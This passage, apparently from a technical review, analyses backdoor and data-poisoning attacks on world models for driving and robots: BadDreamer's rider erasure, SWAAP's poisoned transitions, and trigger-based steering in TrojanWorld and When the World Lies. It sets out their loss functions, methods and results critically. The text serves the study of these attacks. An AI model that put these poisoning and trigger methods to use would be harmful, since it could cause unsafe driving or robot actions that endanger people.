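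This works the same way as the red ball example. If such riders are rare in the clean data, almost every training window that contains one ends with the rider gone, even though poisoned windows make up only a few percent of the set. The model can still predict normal traffic everywhere else. The model also uses the tokens it has predicted as input for later ones, so if the rider is missing from the first predicted frame, he is more likely to be missing from the following frames.

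The false futures look ordinary because they are real footage. The poisoned windows are easier to recognize because anyone who plays one will see the rider vanish. An automatic check for vanishing objects might also catch them.

### Why no driving label needs changing

VaVAM learns to drive from the paths that human drivers took. For each scene, it receives VaViM's description $H_t$, a route instruction $c_t$ and the recorded path $A_t$. The training program mixes the path with random noise $\epsilon$ in a proportion set by $\tau$, and the network $v_\phi$ learns the direction that leads from the noise to the path:

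$$A_t^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau A_t, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau,\epsilon}\left[\big\| v_\phi(A_t^{\tau}, H_t, c_t) - (A_t - \epsilon) \big\|_2^2\right]$$

VaVAM's only information about the road is $H_t$, the description produced by VaViM. From unaltered examples, it learns to slow down or steer away when $H_t$ includes a rider ahead, and to carry on otherwise. If VaViM leaves out a rider who is there, carrying on is what VaVAM has learned to do. Checking the recorded paths would not reveal the attack, because the attacker never altered them.

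In the experiments, VaVAM was trained with clean paths on top of each finished version of VaViM, including the poisoned ones. The results therefore don't show what would happen if a developer swapped a poisoned VaViM into a system whose VaVAM was trained on top of a clean one.

### Results with the rider and with look-alikes

The main test used scenes with the yellow rider in all four context frames, and a looser test also allowed scenes with him in only some. Shuai and colleagues counted the rider as erased if he was absent from all four predicted frames, and the driving as unsafe if VaVAM carried on where it should have slowed down, yielded or stopped. The last two rows of the table show how the model with 5% poisoning treated similar objects that were not the trigger.

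| Poisoning rate | Object in the context frames | Object erased | Unsafe driving | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Yellow rider, all four frames | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 0% | Yellow rider, looser test | 11.3% | 8.7% | 5.7% |
| 2.5% | Yellow rider, all four frames | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 2.5% | Yellow rider, looser test | 77.6% | 72.5% | 61.2% |
| 5% | Yellow rider, all four frames | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
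| 5% | Yellow rider, looser test | 78.4% | 75.3% | 64.8% |
| 5% | Blue-clothed rider | 34.2% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
| 5% | Yellow bicycle | 39.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |

The clean model also lost the rider in nearly a fifth of the main tests, so poisoning accounts for roughly 74 of the 92.5 percentage points. Doubling the poison made little difference to erasure, especially in the looser test.

The backdoor clearly responds most to the yellow rider, and Shuai and colleagues take the lower rates for the look-alikes as evidence that it responds to its intended trigger. But a blue-clothed rider vanished about a third of the time and a yellow bicycle two-fifths of the time, around twice as often as the yellow rider did in the clean model. This spread to look-alikes resembles Nightshade's effect on related words. On the road, it would endanger people the attacker wasn't targeting and make the fault easier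 to discover by accident. It is uncertain how much of the spread comes from the poison, because the researchers report no results for these look-alikes in the clean model.

The yellow bicycle, which shares the trigger's colour, set off the backdoor more often than the rider in the wrong colour did. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that colour matters more than shape, but the difference is small.

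### Does the erasure cause the unsafe driving?

The percentages make it less certain that the false future misleads the planner, even though the column for both failures appears to show this. At 2.5% poisoning, the rider stayed visible in 13.8% of the main tests, and unsafe driving without erasure also occurred in 13.8% of them (83.8% minus 70.0%). The car therefore drove on in practically every test in which VaViM still showed the rider, compared with 81% of those in which the rider vanished. If the rider's disappearance from the predicted frames were what misled VaVAM, the car should have driven on more often when the rider vanished.

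At 5% poisoning, the results do follow the expected pattern. The car drove on in 93% of the tests with erasure and about 55% of those without, though the second figure comes from very few cases. The pattern is similar under the looser test at both poisoning rates.

One possible explanation is that VaVAM uses VaViM's internal description rather than the finished frames. The description might lose the information needed for braking while the decoded picture still shows part of the rider. The strict definition of erasure also makes the result harder to interpret, because a rider who appears in just one of the four predicted frames counts as still there. Unsafe driving in general is a less likely explanation, since at 5% poisoning VaVAM drove unsafely in only 29.7% of the tests with a blue-clothed rider. A more direct test would put the rider back into the internal description, change nothing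 else and check whether the car brakes.

### Counting the test windows

An appendix to the BadDreamer paper lists 28 windows for validating the attack at 5% poisoning and 14 at 2.5%. The main results can't be shares of those windows, because none of the nine percentages from the four-frame test of the yellow rider corresponds to a whole number out of 28 or 14, respectively. For example, 92.5% of 28 would be 25.9 windows. Eight of the nine would fit a test with 80 windows, but 90.3% would not, and Shuai and colleagues don't state the size of the test.

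Allowing only for sampling error, the true erasure rate with 5% poisoning would be between about 85% and 96% if there were 80 windows, or between about 77% and 98% if there were 28. With 80 windows, the improvement from 2.5% to 5% poisoning would amount to five windows. The gap between the poisoned and clean models is too large to be due to chance in either case, but smaller differences may be due to chance.

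The 28 validation windows may also come from very few scenes. If a new window starts at every frame, a run of four edited frames overlaps the context of seven windows, so four runs would account for all 28. The training counts fit this pattern, since the 1,500 edited frames would form 375 runs of four and overlap 2,625 windows, close to the 2,613 in the appendix. If so, the validation windows contain only four inserted riders, and only one in seven poisoned training windows shows the rider in all four context frames.

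The poisoning rate is slightly uncertain too. At the nominal 5%, each pass through the data included 1,707 poisoned windows. That is 5% of the 34,149 training and validation windows combined, but 6.1% of the 28,130 training windows. The researchers may have used the wrong total, or validation windows may also have entered the training data, which would make the tests less reliable.

### Better scores and no moving car

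On ordinary scenes, the poisoned models scored better than the clean one. Their FID, where lower is better, was 23.1 at 2.5% poisoning and 22.8 at 5%, compared with 29.5 for the clean model. Their error in predicting the driver's path was also lower, at 33.7 and 33.8, compared with 37.2. Shuai and colleagues call the scores comparable and conclude that the attack did no obvious harm to normal performance.

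Training a model to erase riders seems unlikely to explain an improvement of more than a fifth in its pictures of other scenes. The fine-tuning runs probably differed in some other way, which would make the clean model an imperfect baseline, but such a difference is unlikely to explain a jump in erasure from 18.8% to 92.5%. Still, a developer who chose among the three models by their scores on other scenes would pick a poisoned one.

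In the tests, VaVAM planned paths from recorded frames rather than in a moving car, so its plans did not affect later frames. As a real car approached the rider, he would appear larger in each new frame. The backdoor might keep erasing him until the car hit him, or it might fail once he looked different from the riders in the poisoned clips. A radar or laser sensor might also detect him independently of the camera.

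The measure of unsafe driving is also crude. In one analysis, Shuai and colleagues counted a path as continuing forward if it ended at least 1.0 ahead of the car. If the unit is metres, a car braking hard from city speed would also be counted, because it would travel farther than that before stopping. They acknowledge that they tested one pair of models, one camera view and one trigger, with no closed-loop driving.

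### Poisoning physics in general

No published study appears to have poisoned general physics, such as gravity or friction, in the large-scale pretraining of a video model. In *BadAction*, Wu and colleagues list earlier backdoors in image and video generators, and none has this aim. In their survey, Liu and colleagues write that a model may learn false causal rules from poisoned trajectories, but they don't cite an experiment that produced such rules in a large video model. The closest work has narrower goals. *When the World Lies* (2026) and *TrojanWorld* (2026) use triggers to steer agents through their world models, while SWAAP alters transitions to mislead a planner.

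The amount of data required may be one reason. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the 70.8 million clips in Panda-70M show something falling freely. An attacker would need about 35,000 false clips to make up 5% of them. If the model averaged what it saw in these clips, this would reduce the gravity it predicts by 2.5%, far less than the errors that unpoisoned generators already make. With a rare trigger, false examples compete with few genuine ones, which is probably why 1,500 edited frames were enough for BadDreamer.

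## Altered transitions that mislead a planner

BadDreamer misled VaVAM, a planner that learned to drive by copying people. Many other agents plan by search, comparing the predicted rollouts of different action sequences and carrying out the best sequence. An attacker who can alter those predictions can change what a robot does without modifying its goals or control software.

### Planning by search

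TD-MPC2, an agent that learns to control simulated robots, plans in this way. It first turns the current observation into an internal code, which serves as the state. It then draws up 512 candidate plans, each three actions long. A learned policy, a network that proposes actions directly, supplies 24 of them, and the rest are random. The world model predicts the states that each plan would lead to, and the planner gives the plan a score:

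$$\text{score} = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h\, r(\hat{s}_h, a_h) + \gamma^H Q(\hat{s}_H)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_h$ in the predicted state $\hat{s}_h$, and $H$ is the length of the plan. The number $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. $Q$ estimates the reward still to come after the last step. The planner keeps the best plans, draws new candidates close to them and repeats this several times. The robot then carries out only the first action of the best plan, observes the result and plans again.

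DINO-WM plans from camera images without a learned policy. It draws all its candidate action sequences at random and scores each by how close its last predicted state comes to a picture of the goal.

Replanning after every action limits the harm from an occasional bad prediction, because each new plan starts from what really happened. It helps much less if the model makes the same mistake every time.

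### How a small error reverses a ranking

Suppose a robot pushes a box along a table towards an edge 1 m away. The robot earns one point per metre that the box slides and loses one point if the box falls off. Its world model predicts slides that are 3% too short.

| Push | True slide | True score | Predicted slide | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.90 m | 0.90 | 0.87 m | 0.87 |
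| Hard | 1.02 m (falls) | 0.02 | 0.99 m | 0.99 |

With an accurate model, the planner would choose the gentle push. With this one, it chooses the hard push and the box falls.

The size of an error matters less than where it occurs. If the hard push sent the box 1.20 m, the same 3% error would give a prediction of 1.16 m. The box would still fall in the prediction, and the planner would choose correctly. An error that lowered both scores by the same amount, even a large one, would do no harm at all. Duan, Zhang and Luo (2026), in *TRAP*, make the same point about planners that compare hundreds of futures. Only the order of the few highest-scoring ones decides what the agent does, so an attacker can ignore the rest. (Their own attack puts a patch in the camera image and doesn't poison any data.)

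### Accurate models that plan badly

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) had already shown, in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, that a world model can predict well and still lead to bad decisions. They started with a model that an agent used to balance a pole on a moving cart. They then adjusted only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the agent perform worse, with a large penalty for any loss of accuracy. The agent's reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's accuracy on validation data rose slightly. Because they changed the model directly, the experiment doesn't show that altering data could have the same effect.

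Accidental errors in training data can also mislead a planner. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) examined a public DINO-WM model for a task called Wall, in which an agent has to go through a door between two rooms. In the training data, the agent moves twice as far in the video frames as in the recorded positions. The model had a normal validation loss, but it predicted that actions would change the agent's position by half as much as they actually do. Its plans solved 39% of the test problems, and 82% after the researchers corrected the positions and fine-tuned the model.

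With the flawed model, the planner's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search and fell to 39% after 30. A plan can score well because it is good or because the model is wrong about it, and a longer search finds more plans of the second kind. The case shows that false recorded states can mislead a planner even when the usual measure of training looks normal. It doesn't show how few wrong records would be enough, because the error seems to have run through the whole dataset.

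### Searching for a harmful false model

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) presents SWAAP, an attack designed to cause such failures. The attacker changes the recorded next state in a limited share of the transitions that a developer uses to fine-tune a world model, and leaves the starting states, actions and rewards unchanged.

Optimizing the altered records directly would require working out how every possible change to the data affects the fine-tuned model, and how that model affects the agent. Hu and colleagues therefore look first for a false world model that would do harm, then for data that would produce it.

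Let $P$ stand for the true dynamics and $P_\psi$ for a world model with parameters $\psi$. A behaviour with parameters $\theta$ earns a total reward $J(P, \theta)$ in the real environment and appears to earn $J(P_\psi, \theta)$ in the model. The search for a false model is then a problem with two levels:

$$\min_{\psi}\; J\big(P, \theta^\star(\psi)\big) + \lambda\, L(P_\psi, P) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \theta^\star(\psi) \in \arg\max_{\theta} J(P_\psi, \theta)$$

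The agent picks the behaviour $\theta^\star$ that looks best in the model (the condition on the right), and the attacker wants that behaviour to earn little in reality (the expression on the left). $L$ is the model's prediction error, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search avoids models with a high $L$.

The attacker's difficulty is that changing the model affects the real reward only through the agent's choice. Calculating how that choice responds to each parameter would be far too expensive. Hu and colleagues instead adjust the model and a harmful behaviour together, and keep track of how far the behaviour falls short of the best one in the model:

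$$q(\psi, \theta) = \max_{\theta'} J(P_\psi, \theta') - J(P_\psi, \theta)$$

When $q$ is zero, no other behaviour looks better in the false model, so an agent that plans with it has no reason to choose differently.

To reduce $q$, the attacker has to know how each parameter of the model affects the reward that a behaviour appears to earn. The transition-gradient theorem supplies this:

$$\nabla_\psi J(P_\psi, \theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(R_t + \gamma V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\big)\, \nabla_\psi \log P_\psi(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\right]$$

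For each step of a predicted future, the last factor is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that next state more likely. The bracket weights this direction by the reward at that step, $R_t$, plus the expected reward afterwards, $V_{t+1}$. The attacker averages the result over many rollouts to find how to make a behaviour look more or less profitable, then raises the apparent reward of the harmful behaviour and lowers that of the best alternative, the same reversal as with the two pushes. TD-MPC2's world model predicts a single next state without probabilities, so Hu and colleagues derive a version for it that tracks how changing a parameter affects the predicted state, and how that state affects later reward.

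The theorem is older than the attack. *Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) contains an equivalent result, *RAMBO-RL* (2022) uses such a result to make agents more robust to errors in their models, and *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) states one under the same name.

The search produces a series of false models. Hu and colleagues tested them in the real environment and chose one with both a low reward and a small prediction error. This took an hour or two on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

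### Turning the false model into data

The attacker cannot install the false model, so ordinary fine-tuning has to produce it. SWAAP first selects the transitions that differ most from the false model's predictions, up to the allowed share. It then adjusts their next states by gradient matching, a technique from earlier poisoning attacks on classifiers.

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters in a direction given by the gradient of its loss. The attacker calculates two such gradients at the victim's original parameters $\psi_0$. One, $G_{\text{target}}$, is the gradient that would result from training directly on the false model's predictions, estimated from 50,000 clean transitions. The other, $G_{\text{real}}$, comes from the fine-tuning set with the attacker's changes. The altered next states are the ones that minimize

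$$(1-\alpha)\big(1 - \cos(G_{\text{real}}, G_{\text{target}})\big) + \alpha \sum_i (d_i - e_i)^2$$

When both gradients point the same way, the cosine is 1 and fine-tuning on the poisoned data starts by moving the model towards the false one. The cosine compares only direction because a gradient's size depends on details such as the batch size. The gradients are matched at the starting parameters, so the match may weaken as fine-tuning changes them.

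The sum is the penalty that keeps the changes inconspicuous. For each altered record $i$, it grows with the difference between $d_i$, the distance the attacker moved the next state, and $e_i$, the distance between the clean model's prediction and the true next state. A larger $\alpha$ gives this penalty more weight and usually weakens the attack. The penalty doesn't control the direction of the change, so even when $d_i = e_i$, the gap a defender would measure between the altered state and the clean model's prediction could be anywhere from zero to $2e_i$.

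### Results on twelve tasks

In the main tests, Hu and colleagues attacked a TD-MPC2 agent whose world model had trained on a million clean transitions. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 more transitions, 500 of them poisoned. They chose training settings that did not make the agent worse when they fine-tuned it on clean data. The tasks came from four collections of simulated robots and bodies.

The table gives the share of reward the agent lost. "Random target" means the researchers replaced the false model with random changes of up to 30% to the true next states. "Model installed" means they gave the agent the false model directly, which a data poisoner could not do.

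| Task | Clean reward | Lost, random target | Lost, SWAAP | Lost, model installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, walking | 868 | 5% | 11% | 65% |
| Humanoid, running | 584 | 3% | 12% | 68% |
| Dog, walking | 798 | 1% | 6% | 34% |
| Dog, running | 637 | 5% | 25% | 58% |
| Cheetah, running | 838 | 1% | 4% | 54% |
| Hand, twirling a pen | 3,574 | 15% | 22% | 23% |
| Hand, reaching | 743 | 11% | 18% | 45% |
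| Arm, pushing | 1,784 | 17% | 8% | 18% |
| Arm, playing soccer | 1,724 | 1% | 14% | 10% |
| Arm, lifting a cube | 193 | 8% | 9% | 30% |
| Arm, picking up a cube | 161 | 2% | 9% | 27% |
| Arm, stacking cubes | 170 | 19% | 17% | 38% |

SWAAP lowered the reward on every task, typically by about a tenth. This is a modest effect for an attacker who rewrites one record in ten and knows the model exactly. Installing the false model directly usually did far more damage, so a model can stay fairly close to the truth and still be harmful, but it is hard to make the victim learn such a model from altered data. In one test on the walking humanoid, Hu and colleagues altered 30% of the records and used a weak penalty, yet the distance between the victim's predictions and the false model's fell only from 0.15 to 0.11, or by about a quarter.

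### How much poison, and how long a plan

The main results use settings that favour stealth over damage, and the penalty was especially strong for the walking humanoid, with $\alpha$ at 0.99. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, the value for most other tasks, the humanoid's reward fell much further, from 866 to 844 with 1% of the records altered, 739 with 5%, 521 with 10% and 242 with 30%. These figures are less reliable than the main results, which average ten independent runs. Their standard deviations reflect only variation between test episodes, and at 10% the standard deviation was 332, more than half the average reward.

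Hu and colleagues also kept the number of altered records at 500 and added clean ones. When the fine-tuning set grew from 5,000 to 25,000 records, the poisoned share fell from 10% to 2%, but the reward recovered only from 521 to 679. The reward lost to the attack roughly halved, while the poisoned share fell by four-fifths. Adding clean data weakened the attack, as it does for Nightshade, but less than it would if only the poisoned share mattered.

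Longer plans made the agent more vulnerable. With 512 candidates and three-step plans, poisoning reduced the reward from 855 to 594. With six-step plans, it fell from 687 to 49, and doubling the number of candidates hardly helped. One would expect this if false predictions compound along a rollout. Hu and colleagues describe the attack as slightly less effective with longer plans, but this fits only the nine-step results, where the clean agent already failed in most cases.

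### Does the attack need both stages?

The evidence does not fully support Hu and colleagues' claim that their tests show both stages to be necessary. The random target keeps the gradient matching but drops the search for a harmful model. SWAAP did better on ten of the twelve tasks, clearly so on soccer and the running dog, but the results differed little on stacking and lifting cubes. On pushing, random changes did about twice as much damage, so the search can even be a disadvantage.

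To test the attack without gradient matching, the researchers copied the false model's predictions directly into the selected records. This reduced the reward on the walking humanoid to 727, compared with 521 for the full attack. The simpler attack worked, but gradient matching appears to make it much stronger. Choosing the records that disagreed most with the false model also made the attack stronger. In the stealthier setting, altering these records left the reward at 775, compared with 822 for randomly selected ones.

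Another attack moves each recorded next state towards one that the agent estimates to have lower value, without using a false model. On the pushing task, its stronger version reduced the reward to 1,666 and SWAAP reduced it to 1,641, a difference well within the variation between runs. SWAAP's altered records stayed closer to the clean model's predictions. But random targets reduced the reward on this task even further, to 1,476, so pushing is a poor task for demonstrating SWAAP's advantage.

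### A planner that works from images

Hu and colleagues also tried SWAAP on DINO-WM with Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. With 15% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, the success rate fell from 92% to 77%. Installing the false model directly lowered it to 72%, so here the poisoned data caused most of the damage that the false model could.

The drop is unlikely to come from an existing weakness in the search, because Tian and colleagues tested a clean DINO-WM on Push-T and found no case in which further searching turned a successful plan into a failing one. But Hu and colleagues call their result early, it covers only one task, and they don't state the number of trials.

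### What the attacker needs

SWAAP's attacker must be able to write to the fine-tuning data. Hu and colleagues consider a developer who regularly updates a robot's world model with new recordings. An insider could alter these recordings, and so could someone who had broken into the logging software or the service that collects the files. Anyone with that access could also delete records or falsify rewards, so SWAAP matters mainly because it is hard to notice. At its main settings, it got past the data checks and the robust training method that the researchers tried.

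The attacker also needs a clean copy of the environment to test false models and to collect ten times as much reference data as the fine-tuning set contains. Such a copy is easy to get for a simulated humanoid, but a real robot would require a similar machine or a very good simulator.

In the main tests, the attacker knows the victim's architecture, original parameters and training loss. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) also assumes full access to the model, for attacks that alter camera images at run time. This assumption is realistic if a developer starts from a published model, as many do with image generators, but much less realistic if a company keeps its model private.

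A smaller test relaxed this assumption. The attacker prepared the poison with a substitute model trained only on the soccer task, while the victim was a TD-MPC2 model trained on many tasks, with a different encoder. With 10% of the data poisoned, the victim's reward fell from 1,380 to 1,115 on soccer and from 1,290 to 1,064 on pushing, nearly a fifth in both cases. This suggests that a similar model can be good enough for preparing the poison. But Hu and colleagues used a weak penalty here, the rewards varied widely, and they don't say how many episodes they ran.

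### From internal codes to recordings

Another limitation is that the main tests altered internal codes. A robot's recordings normally contain camera frames or sensor readings, which the encoder turns into codes during training. An attacker would therefore have to find an observation that produces the altered code, and there may be none that looks natural. Nightshade solves a similar problem for single pictures.

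In a recording, each state usually appears in two transitions, as the next state of one and the starting state of the following one. If the attacker changes only one copy, anyone who compares the two will find the contradiction. Hu and colleagues therefore tried a version of the attack that changes both copies and keeps the following prediction plausible. With 5% of the walking humanoid's records altered, the reward fell to 784, compared with 739 for the version without this restriction. Keeping the records consistent seems to weaken the attack somewhat but doesn't stop it.

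The test with the substitute model is also the only evidence on raw observations. The attacker altered the observations themselves and the victim's own encoder processed them, so the damage doesn't depend on writing codes directly into the victim's data. But the observations in these tasks are lists of numbers, at most a few hundred per time step, and the researchers don't report how unusual the altered ones looked. Producing a believable sequence of video frames would be much harder. DINO-WM works from images, but Hu and colleagues don't report making poisoned images for it. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) describes hiding false dynamics in robot recordings that look safe, though its aim is to corrupt the training data that a world model generates.

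SWAAP also gives the attacker no control over how the agent fails. It lowers the total reward, so a humanoid may stumble or a cube may stay on the table. To cause the hazardous lane change that Liu and colleagues warn about, an attacker would have to make a specific action look best at a specific moment.

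## Hidden triggers that steer an agent through its world model

Unlike SWAAP's attacker, someone who trains the world model can choose how the robot will misbehave. They can publish a model that works normally until a certain object comes into view and then leads the robot to take an action they picked in advance.

### Downloaded world models

Training a world model for a robot takes a lot of recorded experience, and collecting it on real machines is slow and can damage them. Reusing someone else's model is becoming more practical. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* describes adapting a pretrained model to new environments with as few as 50 recorded runs. But such models are still not widely shared. *When the World Lies* uses two test systems because few published world models come with a complete, reproducible control pipeline.

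*TrojanWorld* presents an attack delivered through a downloaded world model. The attacker chooses the training data, the training loss and the optimizer, and knows which decision module will use the model. The results therefore show how a corrupted world model can affect an agent, but they don't show what an attacker could achieve by only adding poisoned samples.

The attacker changes only the world model and leaves the decision module unchanged. The action module in BadDreamer was also unchanged, and it drove on because the world model had erased a rider. Duan and colleagues also call their patch attack on planners a backdoor, although it does not change the model.

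### Agents with a policy and agents that search

TrojanWorld attacked three agents. Two of them, DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer, act through a learned policy that trains on rollouts from the world model but doesn't need them in use. The world model turns the latest camera image and its memory of earlier ones into an internal state, and the policy turns that state directly into an action. The third agent, TD-MPC2, compares many plans before each action.

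An attacker can control an agent that has a policy just by changing the internal state, but controlling an agent that searches requires changing which plan scores highest. One of the rival attacks in the tests trained the world model to predict a high reward for the attacker's action. This had almost no effect on DreamerV3 in simulated walking and spinning tasks, presumably because a trained policy doesn't use predicted rewards when choosing actions.

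*TrojanWorld* describes all its attacks as steering the agent's imagination. That fits TD-MPC2, which scores imagined futures at every step, but in the other two agents the attack works mainly by corrupting the model's representation of the current state.

### Three training objectives

The attacker first trains a normal agent. He then freezes its decision module, keeps a copy of the original world model for reference and continues training the world model with the loss

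$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{wm}} + \mathcal{L}_{f} + \lambda_a \mathcal{L}_{a} + \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_{c}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{wm}}$ is the world model's usual training loss, and $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_c$ weight two of the attacker's three additions.

The term $\mathcal{L}_a$ ties the trigger to the attacker's target action $a^\dagger$. For an agent with a policy $\mu$, it is the average squared gap between the action the agent takes and the target:

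$$\mathcal{L}_a = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{d}\,\big\| \mu\big(f_\theta(h)\big) - a^\dagger \big\|_2^2\right]$$

The history $h$ contains the earlier actions and the camera pictures, the latest of which shows the object. The world model's function $f_\theta$ turns $h$ into a state. The number of controls, such as joints, is $d$. The training program works backwards through the frozen policy to find how the state must change to bring the action closer to the target, then adjusts the world model to produce such a state.

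That method doesn't work directly on a planner, because no gradient passes through the random search. The attacker instead works on the scores. He takes plans that differ only in their first action, the one the robot will carry out, and picks the strongest rivals to the target. If $G(b)$ is the score of a plan that starts with a rival action $b$, the loss for that rival is

$$\max\big(0,\ \eta + G(b) - G(a^\dagger)\big)$$

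The loss reaches zero once the target beats the rival by the margin $\eta$. Plans that would have lost anyway do not affect it. Duan and colleagues argue that attacks on single predictions often fail against planners because the effect fades over a rollout. This loss instead acts on how the plans are ranked.

The term $\mathcal{L}_f$ protects normal behaviour. When the object has never appeared, the policy should choose the same action with the altered world model as with the original. For a planner, the altered model should preserve both the differences between the plans' scores and the action that the agent's learned policy proposes at the start of the search.

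The last term, $\mathcal{L}_c$, makes the effect outlast the trigger by applying the same penalty as $\mathcal{L}_a$ to the first few decisions after the object disappears. During those decisions, the agent's memory is its only evidence that the object was there.

The team removed the terms one at a time from the attack on DreamerV3. Without $\mathcal{L}_f$, the agent's reward on clean runs fell by about 9% on both tasks tested. Without $\mathcal{L}_c$, the agent still took the target action while the object was visible but largely stopped once it disappeared. Without $\mathcal{L}_a$, the attack was less precise but still worked, so training on the moments after the object disappears also teaches the agent much of what to do while the object is visible.

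### How close the agents came to the target

The trigger was a magenta sphere that the simulator drew into the scene. It appeared halfway through each run and stayed for 16% of the run's length. The target was to set every control to 0.5. The researchers measured the deviation as

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} (a_j - 0.5)^2}$$

where $a_j$ is the setting of control $j$. A deviation of 0.026, the lowest average they report, means that the controls were typically within a few hundredths of the target. If controls run from −1 to 1, as is usual in these simulators, an agent that leaves every control at zero has a deviation of 0.5, and one that picks settings at random has about 0.76.

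The tests covered two tasks from each of four collections: DeepMind Control (simple simulated bodies), MetaWorld and RoboDesk (robot arms), and MyoSuite (simulated muscles and joints). The table shows the average of the two tasks in each collection. "Performance lost" is the share of reward lost on DeepMind Control and the share of successful runs lost on the other three.

| Agent | Tasks | Deviation, clean agent | Deviation, sphere visible | Deviation, sphere gone | Performance lost |
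|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | DeepMind Control | 0.957 | 0.030 | 0.138 | 45% |
| DreamerV3 | MetaWorld | 0.914 | 0.277 | 0.251 | 50% |
| DreamerV3 | MyoSuite | 1.028 | 0.213 | 0.020 | 50% |
| DreamerV3 | RoboDesk | 1.168 | 0.322 | 0.305 | 55% |
| R2-Dreamer | DeepMind Control | 0.952 | 0.026 | 0.033 | 47% |
| R2-Dreamer | MetaWorld | 0.929 | 0.306 | 0.250 | 70% |
| R2-Dreamer | MyoSuite | 1.144 | 0.168 | 0.014 | 50% |
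| R2-Dreamer | RoboDesk | 1.193 | 0.319 | 0.379 | 90% |
| TD-MPC2 | DeepMind Control | 0.883 | 0.217 | 0.866 | 18% |
| TD-MPC2 | MetaWorld | 0.752 | 0.423 | 0.702 | 45% |
| TD-MPC2 | RoboDesk | 1.024 | 0.094 | 0.981 | 6% |

The figure of 0.026 is the best case. Control was much looser on the robot arms, though the agents often still followed most of the target. On the MetaWorld task Drawer Open, R2-Dreamer's deviation after the sphere had gone was 0.250, but the cosine similarity between its action and the target was 0.945, so the two pointed in nearly the same direction. An arm with four controls would produce both numbers if it held three at 0.5 and the fourth at its maximum of 1.

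The averages also hide that the attack on the planner, TD-MPC2, seems to have worked on only one of the two MetaWorld tasks. On Drawer Open, the attack lowered the planner's deviation to 0.139 and reduced its successes by 90%. If the average comes from the same runs, TD-MPC2's deviation on the other task, Window Close, must be about 0.71, with no loss of successes.

Taking the target action doesn't always do harm. DreamerV3 lost all its successes on MyoSuite's Object Hold task, so the average loss of 50% implies that it lost none on Key Turn, even though it followed the target closely there. The target action, which sets every control to 0.5, is arbitrary, and an attacker who wanted a particular accident would need to find an action that causes it.

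Without the sphere, the backdoored agents kept at least 98.8% of the clean agents' reward, again averaged over two tasks. On DeepMind Control's Finger Spin alone, DreamerV3 kept 97.6%. Each figure comes from only ten runs. TD-MPC2 scored 27% higher on RoboDesk with the backdoor than without it, so chance or the additional training evidently affected some scores more than the backdoor did.

### After the object has gone

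The sphere appeared halfway through the run, so an agent that earned nothing afterwards would lose about half its reward. On DeepMind Control, DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer lost nearly that much (45% and 47%), although the sphere was visible for only 16% of the run. TD-MPC2 lost 18%, roughly in proportion to the time the sphere was visible. When the sphere stayed in view for a whole run of Finger Spin, TD-MPC2 lost 99.8%.

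The difference probably comes from memory. DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer carry their internal state from one step to the next, so a false state can persist after the picture is clean again, while TD-MPC2 plans afresh from a few recent pictures. On Finger Spin, the attacker had trained DreamerV3 to stay on target for up to eight decisions after the sphere disappeared, but it stayed on target for the remaining 170 or so decisions. On two of the robot-arm tasks, the effect faded gradually.

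A robot might also fail to recover because it is in an awkward position when the sphere disappears. This can't be the main explanation on Finger Spin, where DreamerV3's deviation after the sphere's removal was 0.80 without $\mathcal{L}_c$ and 0.008 with the full attack.

The backdoor rarely activated by accident. On Finger Spin, fewer than 0.05% of DreamerV3's decisions in clean runs came within 0.10 of the target. But the trigger has to appear in nearly the right place. When the team moved the sphere by 2 cm on Drawer Open, R2-Dreamer's deviation while the sphere was visible rose from 0.31 to between 0.36 and 0.51, depending on the direction. At the upper end, the arm was no closer to the target than if it had stayed still. The team sees this as useful flexibility for an attacker, but that seems too favorable a reading for such a small distance.

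The sphere is a simulated object that nothing can collide with. The tests used no real camera and did not vary the lighting. The team acknowledges these limits and leaves open whether the attack works on much larger world models.

### A controller the attacker never sees

TrojanWorld's attacker trains against a particular decision module and supplies both the module and the world model. A developer who downloads only the world model and trains a new policy would avoid that particular setup. *When the World Lies* studies whether a backdoor can survive this change of policy. Its attacker also has full control while training the world model, but loses all access once it is released. The developer then supplies the task, the clean data and the controller, and never sees the trigger before deployment.

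The researchers tested two kinds of developer. One uses a DreamerV3 world model, discards its reward predictor and trains a new one along with a new policy. The other uses LeWorldModel, which plans by searching for actions that lead to a goal shown in a picture.

For DreamerV3, the attacker picks an ordinary internal state $z^\star$, called the anchor, and a target action $a^\star$. If $e$ is the encoder that turns a picture $o$ into a state, $T$ adds the trigger and $f$ predicts the next state, he trains the model so that

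$$e(T(o)) \approx z^\star, \qquad f(z^\star, a^\star) \approx z^\star, \qquad f(z^\star, a) \approx z^{\text{trap}} \ \text{ for } a \neq a^\star$$

Any picture with the trigger leads to the anchor state. From there, the target action keeps the predicted state at the anchor, and every other action leads to a trap state. Further training makes the trap state hard to leave, whatever the agent does next.

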